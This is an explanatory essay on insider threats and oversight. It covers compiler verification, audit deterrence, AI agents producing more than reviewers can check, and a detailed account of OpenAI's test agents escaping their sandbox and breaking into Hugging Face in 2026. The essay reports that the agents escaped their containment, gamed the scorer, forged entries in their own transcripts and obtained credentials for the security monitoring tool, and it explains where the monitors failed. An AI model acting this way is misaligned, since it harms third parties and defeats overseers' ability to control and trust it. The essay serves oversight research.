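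Wheeler wrote his doctoral dissertation on a way to detect such a compiler, developing an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. Diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler with a separate origin. It is easiest to follow when the makers of the suspect compiler say that they built it by having it translate its own source code:

1. The overseer uses the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler. Its executable will look different from the suspect one, because two compilers rarely translate the same text identically. It should behave in the same way, though, because it comes from the same source code.
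2. The overseer uses the new compiler to translate that source code again.
3. The overseer compares the final executable with the suspect one, bit by bit.

The two executables match exactly if the suspect compiler has no hidden changes, because compilers that behave identically have translated the same text. Hidden changes like Thompson's make the executables differ, because the second compiler would not be expected to insert them. Wheeler proved that this check works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers. These included GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small compiler that the check correctly identified as corrupted after another researcher had altered it on purpose.

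One assumption of the check is that the second compiler does not contain the same hidden changes. An attacker could try to corrupt that compiler too, but would have to guess which one the overseer was going to use and make the corruption have exactly the same effect. The overseer can repeat the check with several compilers, or write one and keep it secret. Even an insider who knows far more than the overseer about the suspect compiler gains little from that knowledge when the result depends on a choice the overseer has not yet made.

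Two compilers might share ordinary errors by accident. John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied programs written separately to the same specification and found that when one failed on an input, the others were more likely to fail on it than chance would predict. Wheeler suggests this may happen because some parts of a task are hard for everyone, which would also explain why reviewers share blind spots. But he points out that a hidden change that copies itself takes clever, deliberate programming, so two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same one by accident.

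Anyone can check whether two files match, but producing the files to compare takes skill and good records. When Wheeler tried to recreate a version of GCC from a widely distributed operating system, the distributor's records did not always contain the details he needed. Without those details, even a compiler that has not been tampered with may fail to match. He suggests that trusted organisations could do this work for everyone else and publish the results.

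A match also shows only that the executable came from the source code. An expert still has to read the source code, and programmers have held contests to write harmful code that looks innocent. Diverse double-compiling stops an insider from bypassing that expert, but an overseer who cannot program could confirm a match and still not know what the code does.

### When audits deter

To keep a log that the insider cannot alter, the system immediately sends a copy of each entry to a separate machine, where the insider has no rights and nobody can change or delete earlier entries. This works only if someone else runs that machine and the insider cannot stop or falsify entries before they are sent. Cappelli and colleagues warn that administrators and other privileged users typically run an organisation's logging. If the conditions hold, the log does not itself prevent any action, but it makes investigators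 more likely to be able to prove who did what, and may deter an insider who knows this.

Audits can have the same effect, if they happen often enough and are good enough. Suppose that an insider gains *g* from breaking a rule if nobody finds out, and loses *L* if the employer does. The employer carries out an audit with probability *p*, and the audit reveals a violation that has occurred with probability *d*, the detection probability. The employer then finds out with probability *pd*, so the insider's expected gain from breaking the rule is

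(1 − *pd*)*g* − *pdL*.

Staying honest gains nothing and loses nothing. Breaking the rule is therefore no better than honesty when this expression is zero or less, which means that *g* ≤ *pd*(*g* + *L*). Dividing by *g* + *L* gives the condition for deterrence:

*pd* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If the insider would gain 1 and stands to lose 9, the right-hand side is 1/10, so the insider must face at least a 10 per cent chance of discovery.

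| Share of violations an audit detects (*d*) | How often the employer must audit (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% of the time |
| 50% | 20% of the time |
| 20% | 50% of the time |
| 10% | Every time |
| Less than 10% | No rate is enough |

More frequent audits can make up for an auditor's lack of skill, but only until every piece of work is audited. The employer then has to increase either the penalty or the chance that an audit detects a violation. If each audit has a 5 per cent chance of catching a violation, auditing everything deters the insider only if they would lose at least 19 times what they could gain, and an employer may have no penalty that severe. Detection may be easier to improve, sometimes without hiring a better expert, as the telephone call that exposed Kerviel showed.

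Repeated audits help less than one might expect. If each monthly audit had an independent 5 per cent chance of catching a fraud, auditors would catch about 71 per cent of frauds within two years. But an auditor who misses a trade in January because she doesn't understand it will probably miss a similar one in February, in which case 24 audits are not much better than one.

According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), game theorists have studied such problems since the 1960s, when they began to analyse arms control and disarmament. In an inspection game, an inspector tries to verify that another party is following rules it has some reason to break. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies the idea to ticket checks on public transport as well as to arms control. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses essentially the same condition as the one above,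 that breaking the rules must be worth less than keeping them, and adds a deadline by which inspectors must detect a violation. The deadline matters a great deal for secrets. An audit that found Snowden's copying in July 2013 would have been too late, because newspapers had already begun publishing the documents.

These games also show why an employer may find it hard to keep auditing. If the audits deter everyone, the employer pays for them and never finds anything, so it is tempted to stop. Insiders who expect it to stop will start breaking the rules. Avenhaus and colleagues discuss how an inspector can become a "leader" by announcing a strategy and committing to it. For example, a firm could announce that it will audit a fifth of its privileged accounts every month, chosen at random so that nobody knows whose turn is next.

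A security test doesn't work if the people being tested know the target in advance. Bunn and Sagan describe exercises at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, in which guards had to repel a mock attack. The guards' employer told them up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. The force scored "outstanding" and received $2.2 million in bonuses.

The calculation assumes an insider who weighs gains against losses and has a fair idea of the risk. The decision depends on the insider's own estimate of *pd*, which may be wrong. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow, reportedly believed that he could "get away with it". He worked in counterintelligence and could search the FBI's database for his own name, looking for signs that he was being investigated. An insider who underestimates the risk may go ahead despite a good audit. If the auditors don't understand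 the work, an insider who knows this may correctly judge the risk to be low. A threat of dismissal also wouldn't have stopped the Northern Bank's managers from trying to save their families.

### What the safeguards cost

Nearly all the people whom these safeguards slow down are honest.

| Safeguard | What the overseer needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Knowledge of what access each job requires | Work stops when someone lacks a right they turn out to need |
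| Separation of duties | Two people who will not conspire and whom no one person controls | Handovers and waiting |
| Two-person rule | A second person who can recognise a bad action and is free to refuse | Two people's time for one task |
| Compulsory leave | A replacement who can do the job | The expert's absence and the replacement's training |
| Independent rebuilding | Source code, exact records and someone who can read code | Slow preparation, and mismatches with innocent causes |
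| Logs the insider cannot alter | Someone else to run the log machine and read the entries | Storage and investigators' time |
| Audits | A high enough chance of detection, and the power to punish | Auditors' time and interruptions to honest work |

The delays matter most in a crisis. Suppose a hospital's server fails at three in the morning and the administrator on duty needs a colleague's approval to repair it. If the colleague takes 40 minutes to wake up and log in, doctors go without patient records for 40 minutes longer. The hospital could let administrators act alone in emergencies, but then any insider who can cause an emergency can also act alone.

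Staff also work around rules that get in their way. Bunn and Sagan quote a security specialist's estimate that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless, ineffective or harmful. The number is probably a rough guess, but their examples make the problem easy to believe. Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff leaving the vault had to pass through two radiation detectors. On Thursdays, work in the building next door released enough radiation to set off the more sensitive detector, so staff turned it off. Everyone who worked there would have known that a theft was less likely to be detected on Thursdays.

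Bunn and Sagan warn managers not to rely on any single protective measure. They cite a study of 120 types of seal, the tags and locks that are supposed to show whether anyone has opened a container. The researchers defeated all 120 in ways that the usual inspections did not detect, taking about five minutes on average and using materials from a hardware shop. In another test, an expert carried a radioactive sample through a detector five times. The detector missed it three times, although its makers had been confident that it would work.

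Adding more layers of protection may backfire. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argued that adding guards could make nuclear sites less secure, because each new guard might be a malicious insider. Guards may also leave the work to one another, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

Sagan modelled guards who leave the work to one another. A guard working alone is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard makes every member of the force 15 percentage points less effective. If any one guard is enough to stop an attack and the guards succeed or fail independently, two guards stop 84 per cent of attacks, five stop only 56 per cent, and six stop none. Bunn thought it more plausible that each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. If that proportion is 15 per cent, five guards stop about 92 per cent of attacks, and if it is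 5 per cent, a larger force stops nearly all of them. A larger force also has enough people to apply a two-person rule.

Bunn's version seems more realistic, since many sites employ dozens of guards, who evidently provide some security. But he acknowledged that nobody had published data on how strong these effects are. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated a security system using Sagan's ideas in *How a System Backfires* (2008), and the results supported two of the three. A simulation can show that such failures are possible, but not how strong the effects are in practice. Three code reviewers who must all approve a change could easily behave like Sagan's guards, each assuming that the other two have read it carefully.

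Y-12 had many layers of security in 2012, when an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards would have used to check them had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall and assumed it was construction work. The fences, sensors and cameras could only delay or detect intruders, so they all depended on a guard deciding to investigate.

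## Where are AI systems already ahead of the people who supervise them?

AI systems are most clearly ahead of their supervisors in how much work they produce. In under two years, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, went from writing a few per cent of the company's code to writing most of it. Terry Childs, by comparison, took years to become the only person who could run San Francisco's network. AI systems are also much more skilled than their supervisors in some fields, but have no lead in others.

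### More code than people can read

Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to figures in the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. The average volume of code contributed per engineer per day between July and September was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

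Suppose an engineer spent an hour a day in 2024 reading a colleague's code. Reading 45 times as much code at the same pace would take her 45 hours a day. If she kept to one hour, she would have 80 seconds to read what used to take her the full hour.

The true gap may be smaller. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that Anthropic does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. Anthropic also does not disclose how much of Claude's code goes into use without human corrections.

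The amount of code can also grow faster than the amount of useful work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But when the company polled 130 research staff, the median estimate of the increase in output was about fourfold. The jump from eight times to more than 45 in one quarter may partly reflect a switch from measuring the typical engineer to measuring the average, which a few people running many agents can raise without changing the typical engineer's figure.

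The same caution applies to Claude's share of the code. The Next Web put its share in Anthropic's main products at over 80 per cent in May, but The Decoder reported that the company's leaders already estimated more than 90 per cent if scripts and experimental code were included. Either figure is up from the low single digits in February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code.

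In January, Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, wrote that he had released 27 sets of code changes one day and 22 the next, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). An eight-hour day allows less than 18 minutes for each of 27 changes, including the time to decide what to ask for and check the result. Many small changes need no more time than that, but a reviewer working at this pace has to guess which ones need more.

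### Access and knowledge

An AI agent usually works with permissions from the person who set it up, so it seldom has more access than that person, but it can make use of all that access. A manager who can open 10,000 files may open 20 in a week, while an agent can search all 10,000 in a morning.

Claude has broad access at Anthropic. Montoro reports that it takes part in experiments, prepares training data, writes and reviews code, and helps with automated evaluations and safety audits. Separation of duties normally prevents employees from auditing systems they helped build. Anthropic can assign building and auditing to separate copies of Claude, but the copies probably share many blind spots.

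Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The NSA similarly had to ask its administrators which of them needed their rights. In both cases the overseer depended on the insiders for the answer, though that does not make the answer wrong.

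Agents are also common outside the companies that make them. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A coding agent can typically read and change files and run commands on the user's computer. Employees often grant this access themselves, so a security team may not know how many agents are running on its network. A skilled enough agent can also reach systems that nobody gave it access to, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

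Knowledge of the system is harder to measure, but the share of code that AI writes is a rough guide. When a person writes a program, at least one employee usually remembers how it works and why it was written that way. The Next Web mentions an Anthropic engineer who had not written a line of code in five months. That engineer may know what the new programs are for, but probably knows less about how they work than someone who wrote them would.

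Claude may not remember either, because an agent may start a new session with only the files and notes that someone gives it. But it can reread them within minutes, while a human colleague who has lost track of a large program may need weeks to catch up. The agent is therefore ahead on whatever the organisation has written down.

### Skill, and where people still lead

In mathematics, AI systems have proved results that specialists had failed to prove for decades, some with proofs that a computer can check. Medicine offers more modest examples, such as the interpretation of heart sounds. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) cites published results for an AI tool that told normal heart sounds from abnormal ones with 96 per cent accuracy. In the first part of the paper's experiment, physicians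 received advice that was right 90 per cent of the time but judged only 81 per cent of recordings correctly, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. However, the researchers had written the advice themselves, so the experiment tested the physicians rather than a working tool.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's progress is uneven, with a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. They also expect how quickly AI affects society to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities.

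This is what one would expect from an agent that knows mainly what is written down. A program that calculates invoices either gives the right totals or doesn't, but whether to change the invoices at all may depend on a customer's complaint about the last change, which only two people in the sales department know about and nobody wrote down.

A supervisor who knows the business better than an AI agent does can use that knowledge to check its work, even if she can't read the code it writes. For example, she can ask why an agent that was supposed to correct a total has changed the list of people who receive the invoices. Her knowledge is much less useful if the agent does what she asked and also hides something in the code.

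### Too little time or too little understanding

An overseer can miss a harmful change because she didn't have time to read it, or because she read it but didn't understand it. Suppose one reviewer recognises every bad change she reads, but has time to read only one change in 45, chosen at random. A second reviewer reads every change, but recognises only one bad change in 45. Each catches about 2 per cent of the bad changes.

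Extra reviewers would make up for a lack of time, but if they had the same training, they would do little about a lack of understanding. Spending another month on each change wouldn't help much with that either.

Most professional programmers could probably follow most of the AI-written code they review if they had enough time. But people who aren't programmers also direct coding agents. Anthropic studied Claude Code partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex technical work. Someone who can't read code may be able to tell that a booking page works, but not that it also sends customers' details elsewhere.

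A supervisor who cannot program could learn to, or could find a programmer. But if an AI system outperforms every human expert at a task, there is no better-qualified person to consult. Few supervisors are in that position yet, except in parts of mathematics and perhaps some other technical fields. Supervisors who lack the time to check an AI system's work may also lose the ability to understand it.

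### How agents wear down their supervisors

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the central claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". It starts with an ordinary user, who must judge whether the agent is working safely while trying to get a job done. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than the user can study them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. After approving enough harmless requests, the user stops reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue.

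The user also gets less practice at the underlying work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. As a machine does more, its operator practises less and so is less ready to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job with an agent's help may never acquire the skills to check the agent's work.

Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers took shortcuts when checking an agent's work. They treated its plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of a program. These shortcuts save time, but they fail if the agent departs from its plan or nobody wrote a test for the faulty part. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, likewise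 concludes that meaningful oversight takes more than putting a person in the loop. One of the obstacles it identifies is the difficulty of seeing what the agents do.

Poor checking could then make the agents harder to check. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a system has worked well, and train it to win more approval. A tired user is likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. Training on those approvals would favour more such summaries, which would make the next user even less careful. This could happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential feedback loop, and their evidence is stronger for the individual steps than for the loop as a whole.

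Some of that evidence comes from medicine. The US health research agency AHRQ notes that people rely too heavily on automation particularly when they are rushed or overworked. In a study of colonoscopies, doctors who had routinely used an AI helper found fewer suspicious growths when they worked without it. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* calls it perhaps the first real-world study to document such a loss of skill. But the study compared periods before and after the helper was introduced, and some experts blamed the decline on fatigue, because the doctors were also performing more procedures.

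Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections:

- People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen.
- Better explanations and logs may solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that an explanation can itself be wrong, and that a tired overseer may not read it.
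- AI systems may become so well aligned that they need little oversight. They reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that systems trained on human approval inherit the weaknesses of the people who approve.

The first objection deserves more weight than it gets, because coding agents have been in wide use for less than two years, too short a time to show what they do to a profession's skills. Some of the supporting research concerns chatbots and older kinds of automation, and some consists of developers' own accounts of being bored. Still, if an organisation waits for better evidence, the people who could have done the checking may by then have lost the habit.

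Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotating people between tasks, and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Planted errors could also help an employer tell whether reviewers lack time or understanding. If a reviewer finds the errors in a whole day but not in ten minutes, more time would help. Another remedy is to have people record their own view before they see the AI's. Researchers in Germany tested this on doctors.

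### Forty-eight physicians and a failing assistant

Schlicker and colleagues asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They describe all the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors still working under supervision, and only 11 were experienced. The researchers told participants that the system was 96 per cent accurate, but not that its accuracy would fall from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60 per cent, then 50 per cent, and finally zero.

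The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to see the advice before answering. The other half listened to the recording and answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Everyone could replay a recording as often as they liked. For the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

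Accuracy across both groups fell from 81 per cent in the first ten recordings to 58 per cent in the last ten. There were only two possible answers and the advice in the last ten was always wrong, so the participants rejected it 58 per cent of the time. Yet only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and the number rose only to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Most participants evidently treated each disagreement as a separate case rather than as a sign that the system was failing.

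The group that answered first performed about as well as the other group over the whole experiment, but did worse in the last ten recordings, at 52 per cent against 65. Their unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate, so some participants must have given a correct answer and then abandoned it. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96 per cent accuracy may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the machine, although they say this needs further testing.

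This is weak evidence about experienced specialists in a hospital. The participants heard recordings on headphones and never met a patient, and real systems rarely decline to total failure within 40 cases. Everyone also heard the recordings in the same order of reliability, so tiredness may have contributed. But a real doctor has less time and more distractions, and a real fault may be harder to spot. Digital Health Insights describes another study in which doctors failed to notice a system's classification errors even when they saw evidence that their patients had not healed. The doctors did no better than lay people had in an earlier experiment.

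The participants deferred to a system that they believed was better than they were. They could listen again, and those who answered first often knew the right answer before the system gave the wrong one, so neither lack of time nor lack of understanding fully explains these results. Some of Société Générale's control staff similarly accepted explanations from Kerviel that they could not follow.

Telling doctors to trust themselves more would create another problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors also frequently reject correct advice in favour of their first impressions. Critics of human review argue that if an AI system is consistently better than people at a task, a human reviewer only adds noise. This was true for the first ten recordings, where the system alone would have scored 90 per cent. But the main reason to keep a reviewer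 is that a good system may stop performing well, and in the last ten recordings the participants still caught more than half the errors.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of whether oversight works. One is whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the other is whether they do at least as well as the person alone. The participants failed the first test while the system was reliable. As it got worse, they passed the first test but failed the second, because bad advice made them do worse than they could alone.

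The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers could detect malfunctions more easily than individual doctors by tracking a system's results across many patients, but they would have to choose carefully what to track. In the last ten recordings, the system labeled five normal hearts abnormal and five abnormal hearts normal. A hospital that only counted the labels would have concluded that the system was working perfectly, because half the hearts were labeled abnormal and half really were. It would have had to compare the labels with the patients' eventual diagnoses to discover that all ten were wrong.

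## What did the overseers see when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May but did not discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

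Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's side comes from the technical report it published on 26 August. Three outside researchers also spent six days on its premises, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its response, so the account of what its staff saw is largely OpenAI's own, though it is easier to believe because much of it embarrasses the company.

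### A test with the safeguards off

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In it, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do.

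Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and from other agents. But the agents shared a service called Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages and could reach the internet. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. The agents that did most of the damage ran on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

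### Warnings from May to July

The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet. OpenAI says that at about that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents on the internet without permission. The company does not say which team this was or whether the team told anyone in security.

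On 26 June agents gained administrator rights to the package service. The next day a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI does not explain this decision. The agents had orders to hack something, so their activity may have looked like part of the exercise, much as Snowden's huge file transfers looked like an administrator's normal work. But the agents' task was to attack a particular program, not OpenAI's network. A responder could have asked whoever ran the test whether the agents were supposed to be on that network.

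The agents kept their access for another week. Late on 4 July, their activity overloaded the package service and crashed it. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, and rebuilt it with the known flaw blocked. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board by a different method.

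OpenAI says that at the time of the repair, the existence of the board and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", although its own responders had identified the board on 27 June. The leaders therefore saw a compromised piece of software but not the large group of agents that were looking for ways out and telling one another what they found. As with the alerts about Kerviel, nobody seems to have connected the separate pieces of information.

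### How the two companies found out

The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's internal systems early on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to monitoring software that uses a language model to separate real threats from daily noise. Several signals together revealed the intrusion. By then the agents had gone from running commands on one part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines, in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

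Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". This suggests that it responded more slowly that weekend than it would have liked, though it has not said by how much.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an AI system was responsible but not whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

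OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, this time about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents took control of a machine underneath the service and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Those credentials were part of what the agents might have needed to interfere with the tool, though OpenAI does not report that they did.

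The responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says this exchange was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package service in its investigation.

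| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the agents' first message to an OpenAI team noticing the board | About two weeks |
| From that observation to the security alert of 27 June | About a month |
| From the alert to the break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| From the break-in to Hugging Face cutting the agents off | About two and a half days |
| From the break-in to OpenAI's alert of 19 July | Eight days |
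| From that alert to responders starting to stop the tests | Five and a half hours |
| From that alert to OpenAI linking its agents to Hugging Face | About a day |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to connect the first signs of trouble with the attack, counting from the internal team's observation in May. Early coverage made the company look faster than it was. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* estimated the delay at a week or more.

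### More than 17,000 events

Hugging Face initially counted more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack. Its later replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, contains 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That is an average of one every 11 seconds. An analyst who spent a minute on each action in the replay would need more than seven working weeks to review them all.

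Nobody had to read them all to notice the attack. According to an extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered them afterwards from the agents' logs on an outside computing service, and the count starts two days before the agents got into Hugging Face. The volume mattered more once the company had to work out what the agents had touched, because one overlooked password could have let them back in.

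Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI had turned off such filters for the models that carried out the attack.

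The outside researchers at OpenAI had even more to read. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, of which 700 took part in the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". They used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They had little chance of checking most of its reading by hand, though its involvement does not mean that it misled them.

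### What the agents were after

OpenAI attributes the attack to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join in.

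Training probably made this worse. When the intended tools were missing or broken, some agents explored the surrounding systems, found another way to finish, and received a reward for it. OpenAI found that such exploration increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. Willison dates the start of that model's training to 11 June, about two weeks after the internal team first saw the message board. The board and the unintended route to the internet were still available then. If OpenAI had closed both in May, the model would have had less opportunity to learn these habits.

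OpenAI also says the agents were looking for solutions to the test online. Wijk and colleagues say the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, but they feared the scorer would check how they had obtained it. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. Their account is more convincing on this point, because they examined the agents' messages and reasoning in detail and an agent that can already produce the answer has little reason to steal it. In both accounts, the agents wanted to pass the test and had no grievance against Hugging Face.

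The same fear led agents to tamper with the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined. The entries they noticed were all small trials, though they could not rule out missing better ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different attempts or different logs, but the researchers found the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, so its assurance needs more explanation. Both investigations found that the agents were mainly trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

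### Safeguards that OpenAI was not using

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity. But some of these safeguards are filters for cyberattacks, which would also have flagged the agents' assigned work, so an alert from them would not have shown that an agent had left the test.

A more relevant safeguard is an automatic reviewer, a second model that examines actions requiring extra permissions before the agent carries them out. In preliminary trials on records of the incident, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It also found that the instructions and software used in one of its public products could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than 99 per cent. OpenAI ran these trials itself, after it knew what to look for, but they are still good evidence that it had useful tools it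 was not applying to its riskiest work.

OpenAI's monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, had a similar gap. OpenAI had software for this, but had used it mainly on agents that helped its staff write code, not on research tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since these agents wrote openly about what they were doing, though a model's reasoning is not always a reliable guide to its actions. But the test had carried on after the security tool raised an alert two weeks before the breach, so another alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

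OpenAI's planned changes partly address this. It is extending the monitoring of reasoning to training and tests, restricting internet access, and adding independent barriers. It will also set rules for which warnings staff must pass on and who may stop a test. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. The new rule could cause many needless pauses if most serious alerts are false, and staff under pressure to finish a test may become quick to dismiss them as false. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert.

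### What OpenAI left out, and what its staff had said

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. She also found its report less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the agents' actual messages. Those details would help other developers understand the agents' behaviour, but to judge the overseers, it would be more useful to know why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June and what happened to the observation in May. OpenAI acknowledges that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response and says it is still reviewing its processes.

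Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper's reporters saw the emails. According to an extract in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman responded that the company takes every security report seriously but needs to improve faster, according to 杨's Chinese summary of the Times article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

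Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 (*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, 2026). The staff were worried that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's secrets. That is a different danger from agents escaping a test, so these complaints are weaker evidence of what executives should have expected in July than the two employees' emails, which are much closer to what went wrong.

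### Were the overseers outmatched?

Even competent overseers would arguably have struggled. The agents found flaws in the package service that its maker did not know about, and when OpenAI fixed one, they found another way through. There were hundreds of agents, and they shared each discovery. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026)). Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

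But OpenAI had also neglected ordinary precautions. Many of its agents used the same credentials for the package service. The flaw that let them take over the underlying machine on 19 July was already public. According to Willison's summary of OpenAI's conference talk, some internal accounts also had more rights than they needed, which least privilege is meant to prevent. The company did not apply its existing monitoring of reasoning to these tests, and it had no quick way to stop them all.

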